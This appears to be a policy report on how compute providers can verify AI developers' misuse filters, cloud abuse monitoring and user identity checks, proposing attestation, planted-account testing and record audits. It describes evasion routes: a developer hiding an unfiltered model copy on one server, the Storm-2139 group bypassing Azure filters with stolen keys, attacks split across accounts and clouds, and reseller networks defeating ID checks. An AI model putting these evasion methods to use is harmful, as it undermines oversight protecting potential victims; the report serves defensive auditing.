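Suppose the developer's 50,000 chips are in 6,250 servers of eight chips each. The developer could send the provider valid signed statements from 6,249 servers and run the same model without a filter on the last one. That server would hold only 0.016% of the developer's chips, but eight H200s are enough to run a model with a trillion parameters. Each signature covers only the machine that produced it, so the provider can't use signatures from the other servers to check the last one.

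Because the developer made the weights, locking them doesn't stop it from loading a second copy onto any server it likes, unless it trained the model inside protected memory and never kept an unencrypted copy. To rule out a second copy, the provider has to know about every chip the developer can use and what each one is doing.

The provider can do part of this from its own records. If it bills for 50,000 chips and gets valid statements from servers with 20,000, it knows that the other 30,000 are doing something else. Most of that work will be training and experiments, where researchers change the code many times a day and no auditor could approve every image. Those machines have little need for connections from the public, so the provider could block incoming connections to them on its own network equipment. This would stop outside users from reaching a hidden copy directly. The developer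 could still relay requests through its serving machines, so the approved image should block that.

Chips at other clouds or in the developer's own buildings are a bigger problem. The provider could ask for a full list of them and compare it with other providers' invoices and with chip vendors' sales and location data, but any chips the developer left out would be hard to find. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) lists measures to account for undeclared computing among the checks needed to show that chips only serve permitted models.

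The AViD report mentions a proposal by Mauricio Baker of RAND to make chips prove what is in their memory. The verifier could fill most of a chip's memory with random data and then demand quick answers about it. An H200 has 141 gigabytes, so a chip holding 130 gigabytes of random data has no room for a 70-gigabyte model. This could show that supposedly idle chips are idle, but it doesn't cover undeclared chips.

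A developer probably has little reason to secretly offer the public an unfiltered service, since its customers would reveal it. It is more likely to make a quiet exception for one government or business client, or to have an employee who sells access. Attestation helps considerably against such an employee if few people can access an unencrypted copy of the weights. It does little to stop managers who have decided to deceive the provider.

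### Use on large AI clusters in 2026

AMD's and Intel's server processors and Nvidia's recent AI chips all have some form of protected memory, and the large cloud providers sell access to it. But operators of large AI clusters seem to make little use of it to prove what software they run. The AViD report judged current versions of the technology mostly unsuitable for training at scale, or for serving the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence attests only a chip's firmware and configuration, which would be the same whether or not the server ran a misuse filter.

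In August, noze described logs as the best proof that companies could show an auditor in practice, and noted that Amazon's Bedrock, which hosts other companies' models, does not log requests by default. Zero-knowledge proofs are further from everyday use. Anthropic released FlashProve as a prototype, and *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) describes it mainly as "intermediate progress".

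A provider could today ask a developer to run just its misuse classifier in an enclave and leave the large model outside. Such a classifier often has only a few billion parameters and fits on one chip, where protected memory already works well. The enclave would sign every verdict, and an auditor could then pick logged answers at random and ask for the matching signatures. A missing signature would show that an answer had bypassed the classifier, although the developer could still leave answers out of the log.

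## Misuse monitoring by clouds that host models

A cloud provider that runs a developer's model itself can see directly whether a misuse filter is working, because every request and answer passes through the provider's software. Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry (part of Azure) and Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform mostly work this way. They sell access to models from several developers, mainly to businesses that build the models into their products.

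A cloud can host a model without being able to observe its misuse filter. Microsoft itself runs OpenAI's models on Azure. It also sells Anthropic's Claude on Azure hardware, but says that "Anthropic operates the inference and is the data processor". Microsoft can therefore observe the filter on OpenAI's models but has to rely on Anthropic for Claude's, even when one customer uses both through the same account.

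### What each cloud screens and stores

All three clouds use classifiers, programs that score requests and answers for signs of misuse. The clouds differ in what they store and who may read it. The Bedrock rows below are based on AWS's pages *Data retention* and *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, and the other rows are based on Microsoft's and Google Cloud's current documentation.

| Service and model | What the cloud stores | Who may read it | Shared with the developer? | Who can opt out |
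|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock: Claude Opus 4.8 | Nothing | Nobody | No | No need |
| Bedrock: most OpenAI models | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | Automated analysis only | No | Eligible customers |
| Bedrock: Claude Fable | All traffic, up to 30 days | AWS staff | No | Eligible businesses, until 31 December 2026 |
| Azure: models that Microsoft runs, including OpenAI's | Samples of suspicious traffic, no period given | Microsoft staff, if automated review is unsure | No | Approved customers, mainly those with a Microsoft account team |
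| Google: most Gemini models | Suspicious prompts, up to 90 days | Google staff | Google is the developer | Customers with a master agreement, by default |
| Google: Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) | Prompts and answers, up to 30 days, in the customer's own environment | Google staff, for flagged prompts | Google is the developer | Customers with a master agreement avoid human review but not storage |
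| Google: Claude Fable, GPT Astra | All traffic, up to 30 days | Google staff, for flagged prompts | Yes for Fable 5; developers may also run automated checks | Projects that the developer approves |

Large companies usually have a negotiated contract, called a master agreement, and small ones usually don't, so Google and Microsoft watch small customers most closely. That is reasonable if the worry is an anonymous criminal with a new account, but less so if the worry is a criminal using a password stolen from a large customer such as a bank.

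AWS's two pages on Claude Fable differ slightly about human review. One limits it to traffic that a classifier has flagged, while the other allows AWS staff to review any request.

Customers can check part of this themselves. If an AWS account is set to store nothing, Bedrock rejects any request to Claude Fable with an error message, which anyone with an account can confirm in a few minutes. On Azure, the "ContentLogging" setting reads "false" when Microsoft has switched off storage for abuse monitoring. But these checks only show whether storage is on. AWS can observe whether anybody analyses the stored traffic, while outsiders have to rely on its declaration.

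### Retention rules for the strongest models

Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires every cloud to keep prompts and answers for at least 30 days as a condition of access to the company's strongest models. The rule applies to all versions of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos released since June 2026, while older Claude models keep their previous terms. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but has extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Only approved partners can use Mythos 5, so if Fable 5's safeguards fail, the public has something close to the restricted model.

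The main argument for storage, given in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, is that sophisticated attackers split their work across many sessions and accounts. One account might ask how a hospital's booking software handles logins, another for help with a script that tries passwords, and a third how to compress a large database. A classifier that judges each request alone and then discards it has no basis for blocking any of them.

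Clouds apply different monitoring rules to OpenAI's models. Google stores all traffic to GPT Astra, but Bedrock stores only flagged traffic for nearly every OpenAI model it hosts. Microsoft warns that it may set stricter criteria for switching off monitoring on "some advanced Models", which it doesn't name. An attacker who knows the terms can choose the cloud that stores the least traffic.

When Fable 5 launched on 9 June, Bedrock customers had to let AWS share their prompts and answers with Anthropic, which required human review, according to AWS. AWS now reviews the content itself and shares none of it with model developers. Google still requires customers to share Fable 5 data with Anthropic.

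The new AWS arrangement is better for privacy but makes attacks split across clouds harder to spot. If an attacker uses one account on Bedrock and another on Google Cloud, AWS can examine the first and Anthropic the second. Neither company has information about both accounts unless AWS passes on its suspicions, which it could do without sharing the underlying text.

A hosting cloud can also withdraw specific models while keeping others available. Three days after the launch, Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all users because of a US export-control directive, and the other models on Bedrock stayed available (InfoQ, 2026).

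### From classifier to suspension

Suppose a software company sells a coding assistant built on an OpenAI model that Azure hosts, and a user asks it for a program to break into a hospital's network. Microsoft describes the stages such a request can go through.

1. Classifiers score the request and the answer for harmful content while the model is working. Azure can block either one.
2. Another program looks for patterns in the software company's use as a whole. Frequent or severe violations raise the score, as do signs of intent, such as repeated attempts to trick the model out of its safeguards.
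3. An AI model may review a sample of the suspicious requests and answers. The monitoring system doesn't store what this model reads.
4. If the AI model is not confident enough, a Microsoft employee may read the material, using a secured computer and with a manager's approval.
5. If the review confirms abuse above a threshold, Microsoft emails the customer, who can usually explain or fix the problem.
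6. If the customer does neither, or the abuse is severe or keeps recurring, Microsoft may suspend or end its access.

Microsoft designed the later stages for recurring abuse, so a single well-disguised request that gets past the first stage may never reach a reviewer.

The email goes to the software company, because the user is not Microsoft's customer. The company has to work out which of its users sent the request, and if it can't, Microsoft's remaining sanction affects all of them. AWS also contacts customers by email and may suspend those who don't reply, so a company that doesn't check an old inbox could lose access. For images of child sexual abuse, AWS may block the request, review the image and report it to the authorities without first asking for an explanation.

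### The same request on a rented server

If the user instead rents two H200s and installs an open model whose refusals someone has trained away, none of these stages exists. The request reaches the server encrypted, and the cloud provider sees only that some data arrived, the chips worked and some data left. For a model with 70 billion parameters, an answer of 2,000 tokens takes about:

2 × (70 × 10⁹) × 2,000 = 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations

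That is about 0.3 seconds of computing for one chip at peak speed, and the answer is about 8 kilobytes of text. A harmless answer of the same length would produce the same readings.

The provider will most likely find out from the victim. If the hospital finds the server's internet address in its logs and complains, the provider can match the address to an account and a payment. But the attacker may write the program on the rented server and launch the attack from somewhere else, and then the hospital's logs won't lead to this provider.

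Some services fall between hosting and rental. Customers can deploy customised versions of Amazon's Nova models through SageMaker, an AWS service for running models. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes automated screening of these models, in which no AWS employee reads the requests or answers. A provider can therefore screen a model that the customer has altered, as long as the model runs on the provider's own serving software.

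### Microsoft's case against sellers of stolen Azure access

The best-documented example of misuse of a hosted model began with stolen API keys, the codes that programs send with each request to identify the paying customer. In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using customers' keys to generate illicit content on its Azure OpenAI service, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. It found that the thieves had collected the keys from public websites. Microsoft sued ten people that December and made the case public in January 2025.

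The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, used the keys to run a business. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes how the group's members altered what the AI services would do, resold access and gave buyers detailed instructions. The buyers produced sexual images, including intimate images of celebrities who had not consented.

The group got around Azure's content filters, which should have refused such images. Azure also accepted the requests as coming from paying customers, because they carried genuine keys and imitated normal traffic (Schneier, *Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against AI “Hacking as a Service” Scheme*, 2025). The case shows that a hosting cloud can find misuse, but not that its automatic monitoring works well, because it is unclear whether a classifier or a person first noticed the problem.

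The operation also extended beyond Azure. Microsoft alleges in its complaint that one defendant's version of the software used what appear to be stolen Google keys. That version could keep working even if Microsoft cancelled every stolen Azure key.

When a key is stolen, the usual sanction of suspending the account punishes the company that owns the key, so replacing the key is a better first step. AWS now has a tool that compares each user's calls to AI models with past activity and reports anything unusual as a possible sign of theft, though AWS gives these warnings a low default severity. The tool would probably notice if an accounting firm's key were suddenly used to generate thousands of images at night, but a thief who used the key sparingly during office hours would be much harder to spot.

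### Missing error rates

None of the three clouds seems to publish how much misuse its monitoring catches or misses, or how many innocent customers it suspends. Anthropic reports "substantial evidence of attempted misuse" in recent months, but gives no count to compare with total use.

The closest available measurement is Anthropic's statement, relayed in Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, that Fable 5's safeguards step in during fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure measures how often the safeguards trigger and gives little evidence of how often they are right. Suppose a service has a million sessions a day, 100 of them malicious, and its safeguards trigger in 4%. Even if they catch all 100, the other 39,900 interventions affect people who meant no harm.

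That may be tolerable for Fable 5, because an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. But such evidence is too weak to justify suspending an account, which is why Microsoft looks for patterns and reviews them before acting. For the same reason, a provider should ask a developer for separate error rates for blocked requests and suspended accounts.

False alarms are hard to avoid because the same words can have innocent and criminal uses. AWS concedes that its safety mechanisms can't distinguish malicious intent from legitimate need, and gives the example of police analysts reviewing threatening messages. In May, Le (2026) complained on Microsoft's support forum after Azure blocked a start-up's OpenAI resource. A Microsoft moderator replied that the block was intentional and that the abuse-detection system had triggered it because of unusual behaviour. The start-up may have done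 nothing wrong, but it was using free credits and did not want to pay for support to find out why it had been blocked.

### Customers who don't want anyone to keep their data

Many businesses buy hosted models under zero data retention, meaning that the host deletes each prompt and answer after replying. Anthropic's June rule ended this option for its best models, and several large customers objected. Microsoft reportedly restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 because of the rule, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review*. InfoQ (2026) quotes a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, bans Anthropic's models on Azure because flagged content can leave Azure for review by Anthropic.

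Securosis, a security research firm, argued that the original terms removed the main reason to use Bedrock, which was that data stayed inside AWS. AWS has largely answered this objection by moving the review in-house.

Some companies also fear that model developers will train on their secrets. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* reports that some large users now regard zero retention and isolated servers as vital. Anthropic and OpenAI both say that they don't train on business customers' data by default. Theft is probably a stronger reason for concern, because stored prompts are valuable and attackers spent months stealing them from three smaller hosting firms in 2026.

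A server with no outside connection protects the customer's data most thoroughly, but it leaves the host nothing to monitor. Cloud providers and developers have devised three compromises for customers who stay connected.

The first is to screen traffic without storing it. For customers with "modified" monitoring, Azure runs automated checks but does not store traffic or have people review it. Microsoft acknowledges that this may make detection less accurate. If the checks find signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft can limit the customer's access or ask it to accept human review. Such screening should catch blatant requests but not an attack split into harmless-looking pieces.

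For most OpenAI models, Bedrock stores only what a classifier flags. This intrudes less than storing everything and still gives an investigator something to read. But the investigator can't see the harmless requests around the flagged one, and those may be what reveals the user's plan.

The newest compromise stores everything in the customer's own cloud account. Anthropic designed its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with more than 100 customers and began introducing the system this autumn. Anthropic's software searches recent traffic for serious misuse and stolen credentials, then sends warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with zero retention, though real-time classifiers still apply and Anthropic can withdraw the exception after misuse. OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August, according to The Stack.

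This would suit a bank whose key has been stolen, because the bank wants to catch the thief as much as Anthropic does. It is a much weaker safeguard when the customer itself misuses the model, since the warning goes to the suspect. The host could reduce this risk by limiting the option to companies it knows well. But a thief who steals the key of a company with the temporary exception for zero retention would presumably get the exception too, and Anthropic says such thefts are hard to detect without monitoring traffic.

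OpenAI reserves the right to end zero retention for a particular customer and model if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It would then store and review flagged content from that customer. This sensibly avoids storing everyone's data because of a few suspects. But OpenAI promises to notify the customer in writing beforehand, and a dishonest customer could use the warning to stop in time or move elsewhere.

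### Testing an API that the developer runs itself

The developer with 50,000 chips probably serves its model through its own API, so the compute provider can't observe the filter. The provider could instead have an independent tester examine the API. The contract should authorise the tests, because a developer's terms of service normally forbid what the tester has to do.

The simplest test uses prompts from categories that the tester and developer agree on beforehand. The tester sends hostile requests, such as asking for help breaking into a mock hospital network that the tester owns, and counts how many get a useful answer. If none of 300 requests succeeds, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar requests would. The developer shouldn't see the exact wording in advance, because it could train the filter to recognise those specific requests.

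If a safeguard fails on 1% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 different wordings has a 63% chance that at least one works. The developer therefore also needs to notice the failed attempts and act on the account, and testing the safeguard on a list of separate prompts doesn't measure whether the developer does this.

The tester can also pick 300 requests at random from the developer's logs and check that each has a classifier score, that rerunning the classifier gives roughly the same score, and that staff followed up on serious cases. If 1% of requests had skipped the classifier, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The tester can do this on the developer's premises and start with scores and times, so that it reads private messages only when something looks wrong.

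A log sample can't reveal requests that the developer left out. Planted accounts help find these omissions because the tester knows exactly which requests were sent and can ask to see the entries. The tester opens and pays for these accounts like any other customer, then uses them normally for a few weeks. Only a few senior people at the developer should know about the test, and none of them should know which accounts are involved. The tester then misuses the accounts in different ways.

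- One account keeps trying to talk the model out of its safeguards. The tester records how long it takes before anyone reacts.
- Five accounts each ask for one harmless-looking part of an attack on the mock hospital. This tests whether the developer connects activity across accounts.
- One account's key suddenly appears in another country with 50 times the usual traffic, as if someone had stolen it.
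- One account has zero retention, if the developer offers it. A filter that works well for ordinary customers may do much less for exempt ones, so the provider should also ask what share of traffic is exempt.

Planted accounts are slow and expensive, so each test will use only a few. If a test uses ten and the developer catches them all, the tester can be 95% confident only that the developer would catch at least 74% of similar accounts. That result is still far more informative than a written description of the monitoring system.

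Some of the planted accounts should be innocent but look suspicious, such as one for a hospital security engineer who constantly asks about attacks on hospital software. Otherwise a developer could pass the test by suspending everyone who mentions hacking.

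## Checking a developer's identity checks on its users

A tester learns what the developer asks of new customers when opening a planted account, before misusing it. The compute provider also needs to know this, but it has no contract with the model's users, so it can't ask them for a passport. If it only rents out machines, it never learns their names. It therefore has to verify that the developer checks their identities.

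Developers often reach users through another company, such as one that sells a coding assistant built on the developer's model, and may then know nothing about those users.

A popular developer may sign up thousands of users in an hour, many of whom pay nothing, so it can't investigate each one the way a cloud provider can investigate a large tenant.

### What developers ask for in 2026

Most people can use the leading chatbots without showing ID. OpenAI asks for government ID only occasionally, according to *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes checks for "a few use cases", including access to certain capabilities. OpenAI asks for much more from anyone who wants a model that refuses fewer requests in security or biology work.

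| Access | What the applicant supplies | What the developer still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ordinary account | Occasionally a government ID | Who most of its users are |
| OpenAI, verified API organisation | Depending on the feature, company details and intended use, or a physical ID and sometimes a selfie | Who the organisation's own users are |
| Anthropic, individual asked to verify | A physical ID and sometimes a live selfie | Whether somebody else uses the account |
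| Anthropic, business asked to verify | Legal name, address, registration number, and a representative's ID | Who the business's own users are |
| OpenAI, cyber access for individuals | An ID check, a paid plan and a hardware security key | What the person does with the answers |
| OpenAI, biology access for organisations | Identity, affiliation and a research purpose | Whether the stated purpose is the real one |

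OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* explains that the company may compare a business's details with official registers, and that each person can verify only one account or organisation. This limit is useful against networks of false accounts, because somebody who wants 500 verified accounts has to find 500 people. But an applicant who fails verification keeps their existing access, so the check protects only the features that require it.

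Daybreak is OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity work, with about 2,000 approved organisations by OpenAI's count. In its lower tier, Blue, some ordinary models refuse fewer requests. The higher tier, Red, gives organisations specialised cyber models after a separate approval. Individuals with Blue access must log in with a physical security key, a small device whose secret nobody can copy. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* points out that the ID check connects a person to the account once, while the key protects the account at every later login. When a user registers a key, the key signs a statement of its make and model. This is technical proof only that the user holds a genuine key, because a verified researcher could still lend the key to a friend.

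Organisations that want the strongest cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber, must also send their requests from an approved internet address. This rule would have seriously hindered the group that resold stolen Azure keys, because the keys would not have worked from buyers' computers.

Even these stricter checks can fail. OpenAI acknowledges a technical fault in its verification process, after which it removed the affected Blue accounts' access and asked some users to reapply. It doesn't say what the fault was or how many accounts were affected. Presumably it had approved some people without a complete check, and an auditor should ask how long that went on and what those accounts did in the meantime.

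Biology access relies much more on the applicant's word. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, the customer warrants that its answers are true and must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. On the form, the customer also confirms that it has controls against dishonest insiders and a named person in charge of them. An auditor could ask OpenAI how many reports it has received. If hundreds of institutions reported nothing in a year, some of them probably weren't looking for misuse. OpenAI's specialised life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, is open only to approved users, and *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* states that a subscription doesn't include access.

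Anthropic has a similar restriction on Claude Mythos 5, and Google Cloud presumably knows who signed each of its master agreements.

### The 24,000 false accounts on Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and the three companies allegedly used the answers to train their own models. This technique, called distillation, is lawful and common when developers apply it to their own models. Anthropic says these campaigns broke its terms of service and its ban on commercial use from China.

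MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic connected the accounts through internet addresses, technical details attached to the requests, and tips from other companies that had seen the same behaviour. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests with coordinated timing. Details in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax while the copying was still going on. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

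According to Anthropic, such companies buy access from resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once. It mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests, opened a new account whenever Anthropic banned one, and spread its traffic over Anthropic's own API and other companies' clouds. The 24,000 accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so it averaged at least 3,400 exchanges per account.

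None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story. Anthropic competes with all of them and used the case to argue for export controls. It described its evidence but didn't publish the logs, so outsiders can't check which company was behind which account. Its claim that the accounts existed is easier to believe, because a company gains little by exaggerating how often people got past its own checks. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek employees to a House committee, according to Just Security.

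Copying a model is different from breaking into a hospital, although Anthropic argues that the copies are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards. A reseller that can get 20,000 accounts past sign-up can also sell one to anybody, including someone who wants to break into a hospital.

Anthropic seems to have introduced passport checks widely only afterwards, so this doesn't show that they don't work. TechRadar reported in April that Claude users would soon need ID for certain capabilities. In February, Anthropic said it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that false accounts used most. These groups are hard to check, since a genuine student or a month-old company may have few documents to show.

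Suppose a reseller can pay people $50 each to pass an ID check and hand over the account. Then 20,000 verified accounts cost $1 million, and replacing each banned account costs another $50. This would hurt the reseller's business, but someone who wants help with an attack on a hospital needs only one account. ID checks are therefore a much better defence against bulk copying than against a single determined criminal. The account would be in the hired person's name, which gives investigators somewhere to start but may not lead them to the user.

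Anthropic exposed the networks using payments, timing and technical traces that appeared once the accounts were in use. It doesn't mention any document collected at sign-up as part of the evidence. A compute provider that asks only how a developer checks new customers would miss the later checks that exposed these networks.

### Reading the procedure and sampling the records

An independent auditor can examine a developer's identity checks in four ways.

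| Method | What it catches | What it misses | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the procedure | Missing steps, exempt groups | Staff who ignore it | None |
| Sampling records | Careless approvals, incomplete files | Genuine documents that someone lent or sold | High for the people in the sample |
| Test purchases | False applications that get through | Rare failures, and the reason for a failure | Very low, since testers use their own details |
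| Examining linked accounts | Networks run by one group | A single false account | Affects all users, even if codes replace names |

The auditor should find out what share of accounts and traffic the identity-check procedure covers. If only 3% of users see an ID check, the developer could carry it out perfectly and still not know who the other 97% are. The auditor should also ask who can make exceptions. OpenAI tells customers that its support staff can't override a verification result, which removes one reason to bribe staff but also makes a wrong refusal harder to correct.

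To see whether staff follow the procedure, the auditor picks accounts at random and checks the records behind them. If 2% of all accounts are false, the chance that a sample of 150 contains at least one is:

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95

The 95% figure assumes that the auditor recognises every false account in the sample. If the auditor recognises only half of them, the chance falls to 78%, and the sample must grow to about 300 to bring it back to 95%. People hired to pass the check are the hardest to recognise, because their passports are genuine and their selfies match. Telephoning a business on a number from an independent directory would expose some borrowed company names, but the hired person could also be paid to answer that call.

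The rarer false accounts are, the larger the sample an auditor needs. On a service with 10 million accounts, 24,000 false ones would be 0.24%. A sample of 150 would have only about a 30% chance of including one, and the auditor would need about 1,250 records for a 95% chance. Taking separate samples from the groups that resellers prefer, such as start-ups and students, and picking some accounts in proportion to their traffic would be more efficient. Selecting by traffic would have made Moonshot's accounts more likely to be picked, because each had thousands of exchanges.

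The provider and the developer should agree beforehand on what counts as failing an audit. If a single false account in a sample of 150 counts as a failure, a developer with only 0.1% false accounts would still fail about one audit in seven. If the auditor finds three, the best estimate is that 2% of accounts are false, but the true share could plausibly be from 0.4% to nearly 6%. When an audit finds a few false accounts, it makes more sense to check a larger sample than to cut off 50,000 chips.

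Inspecting the records intrudes on users' privacy, since they can include passports and photographs of faces. Persona, which carries out Anthropic's checks, holds these records, and Anthropic can view them on Persona's platform without keeping copies. An auditor could do the same under supervision, without taking any records away. But Anthropic promises users that it won't share their identity data with anyone except its fraud-prevention partners, unless the law requires it. It would probably have to change that promise, or appoint the auditor as one of those partners, before the first inspection. Business records are a better place to start because much of the information in them is already public.

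### The 1918 influenza orders

Companies that make DNA to order similarly receive mostly harmless requests and have to decide when to ask who the customer is. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested how well these companies did this by ordering fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people. The screening they tested dates to October 2023, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *MIT researchers ordered and combined parts of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus*.

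Esvelt (2024) told a Senate committee in *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences* that the team had FBI approval. The buyer used a pseudonym, had no background in influenza research, and falsely claimed to work for an organisation that does no laboratory work. US guidance at the time advised companies that found a worrying sequence to ask the customer's biosafety officer whether the research was legitimate. The team designed the orders so that a company following that guidance would notice them.

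Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026) report in *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening* that 36 of the 38 companies shipped the influenza fragments. Only one of the 36 asked for evidence of authorisation, because it had noticed fragments of the gene for the poison ricin, which the researchers had also ordered. It sent the influenza fragments without comment. Some weeks after law enforcement was due to have spoken to the companies, the researchers ordered again from eight of the companies that had shipped, without disguising the sequences, and all eight shipped again.

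The companies hadn't broken the law, because US rules covered the virus's complete DNA but not fragments. Several members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the industry's trade group, told the researchers that they had detected the sequences and shipped them because each fragment was legal and harmless on its own. They couldn't see what the customer had ordered elsewhere. Some added that they would lose business to less careful competitors if they demanded authorisation. The trade group had already asked Congress to regulate the industry, according to Esvelt.

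Members of the trade group shipped in 12 of 13 cases and other companies in 24 of 25, according to ACSH, an American science advocacy group, so membership made little visible difference. Yet some members had noticed the sequences. A test purchase shows whether a company ships the goods but not why, and a company that never screened needs a different remedy from one that screened and shipped anyway. The auditor should therefore interview the company afterwards, as the researchers in effect did.

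As with the security of model weights, the complaint about competitors is a reason to put identity checks into a compute provider's terms, because those terms can bind rival developers too. Edison and colleagues found some evidence in France that binding rules work where voluntary ones don't. After France publicised its rules on DNA fragments in 2024, companies serving French researchers adopted screening tools that they had earlier declined even when offered them for free. However, the French rules carry criminal penalties, which a private contract can't impose. A 2026 open letter published by GEN, a biotechnology magazine, asks legislators to make screening mandatory.

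### Test purchases at an AI developer

A tester could check a developer's identity checks by applying for access to a model. Forging a passport would be a crime in most countries, but some useful attempts need no forgery, so the tester should use real people who have agreed to take part. The developer's management should authorise the test without telling the staff who review applications.

- A tester who has already verified one account tries to verify a second with a different email address.
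- Another holds a printed photograph of their own passport up to the camera, where the rules demand the physical document.
- A real charity with no laboratory applies for biology access and describes laboratory research as its purpose.
- A verified tester lends a security key to a colleague abroad, who then logs in.
- A security engineer at a small, little-known company applies honestly. If the developer refuses, its checks may be keeping out the people they are meant to admit.

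Every test except the login abroad ends when the developer approves or refuses, so nobody has to ask the model for anything dangerous. If the developer refuses all 20 of 20 false applications, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 14% of similar ones would succeed. That would be a good result for a first test, but a reseller with 20,000 accounts to fill can try far more than 20 times.

OpenAI and Anthropic both use Persona for identity checks. A trick that fools Persona's camera check might work at both companies, though they may use different settings. Persona should also agree to the tests, and the auditor should tell both developers about any weakness found in Persona's checks.

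### Looking for accounts that belong together

The auditor can look for networks by checking whether supposedly separate customers share a payment card, a device or an internet address. The developer can withhold names and replace each card number, device and address with a code, using the same code each time that item appears. It should generate the codes with a secret key, because otherwise anyone could try every possible card number to find the one behind each code. If 300 accounts share card 8F2C, the auditor can see this without learning whose card it is, and ask the developer to explain.

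Accounts may share a payment card or internet address for legitimate reasons. A university might pay for 300 students with one card, and thousands of people in an office building can share an internet address. Several links together are more suspicious, especially if the accounts also send nearly identical requests at coordinated times. Even then, someone at the developer has to investigate each group before closing it, or a university could lose all its accounts at once.

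A developer with good checks will already have looked for such groups, so the auditor should compare the results with the developer's records. If the auditor finds 40 suspicious groups and the developer had already investigated 35 of them, its staff are carrying out the checks. If it had investigated only two, a well-written sign-up procedure is weak evidence that the checks work. A tester can also open 20 accounts that share one card and count how many are still open a month later.

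This method intrudes most on privacy in one respect, because it covers every customer instead of a sample of 150. Codes reduce the intrusion but don't remove it, since a pattern of times and places can identify a person even without a name. The auditor could work on the developer's computers and take away only the number of groups found.

The analysis also has to include customers who reach the model through other clouds. A customer of Amazon Bedrock pays Amazon, so Anthropic may never see the customer's payment card. The two companies could compare card numbers in coded form if both used the same secret key to encode them. Anthropic says it already shares technical signs of these campaigns with cloud providers and other developers.

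## Safeguards written into large compute contracts

A compute provider could require tests in its contract of a developer's security, misuse filter and identity checks. Few large compute contracts are public, but companies have disclosed some details of three supply relationships. Microsoft supplies compute to OpenAI and to G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic.

If the developer with 50,000 chips agrees to have its misuse filter tested every six months, the contract should set a passing score, give a tester the right of access, name someone to settle disputes about the result, and state what happens if the filter fails. None of the disclosed terms clearly does all of this for a misuse safeguard.

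| Term | What it measures | Who may inspect | Who decides | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42, assurance agreement (2024) | Nothing that either company seems to have published | The US and UAE governments have "oversight" | Arbitrators in London | Financial penalties |
| Microsoft and OpenAI, safety board (from 2021) | Whether a model crosses capability thresholds | Both companies, before release | Both companies | None disclosed |
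| Microsoft and OpenAI, panel on artificial general intelligence (2025–26) | Whether a system meets an agreed definition | Independent experts | The same experts | Some of Microsoft's rights end |
| SpaceX and Anthropic, as Musk described it (2026) | Harm to humanity | Nobody named | Presumably Musk | SpaceX takes back the chips |
| SpaceX and Anthropic, as securities filings describe it (2026) | Nothing | Nobody named | Either company | The contract ends after 90 days' notice |

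### Microsoft's assurance agreement with G42

In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, whose dealings with Chinese companies had worried US officials. The two companies also signed the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which Microsoft (2024) called a "first-of-its-kind binding agreement" on secure and responsible AI. Despite its name, it is a contract between the companies, which drew it up in consultation with the US and UAE governments.

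Microsoft and G42 promise to obey US and international law on trade, security, responsible AI and business integrity, and to apply "world-class best practices". They already had to obey the law, and an auditor can't fail a company for missing best practices without knowing which practices the contract means. The detailed terms may well list these practices, but neither company seems to have published the terms. For customer checks, G42 mentions a 2024 corporate policy on whom it and its affiliates refuse to do business with. This policy is weaker than a contract term if G42 can change it on its own.

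Five months after the announcement, the companies reported in Microsoft's *Another important step in advancing responsible AI to serve the world* (2024) that they were carrying out the agreement with "support and oversight" from both governments. This is their own account, and neither company seems to have published an audit since. The UAE government was also unlikely to be critical, because its national security adviser chaired G42.

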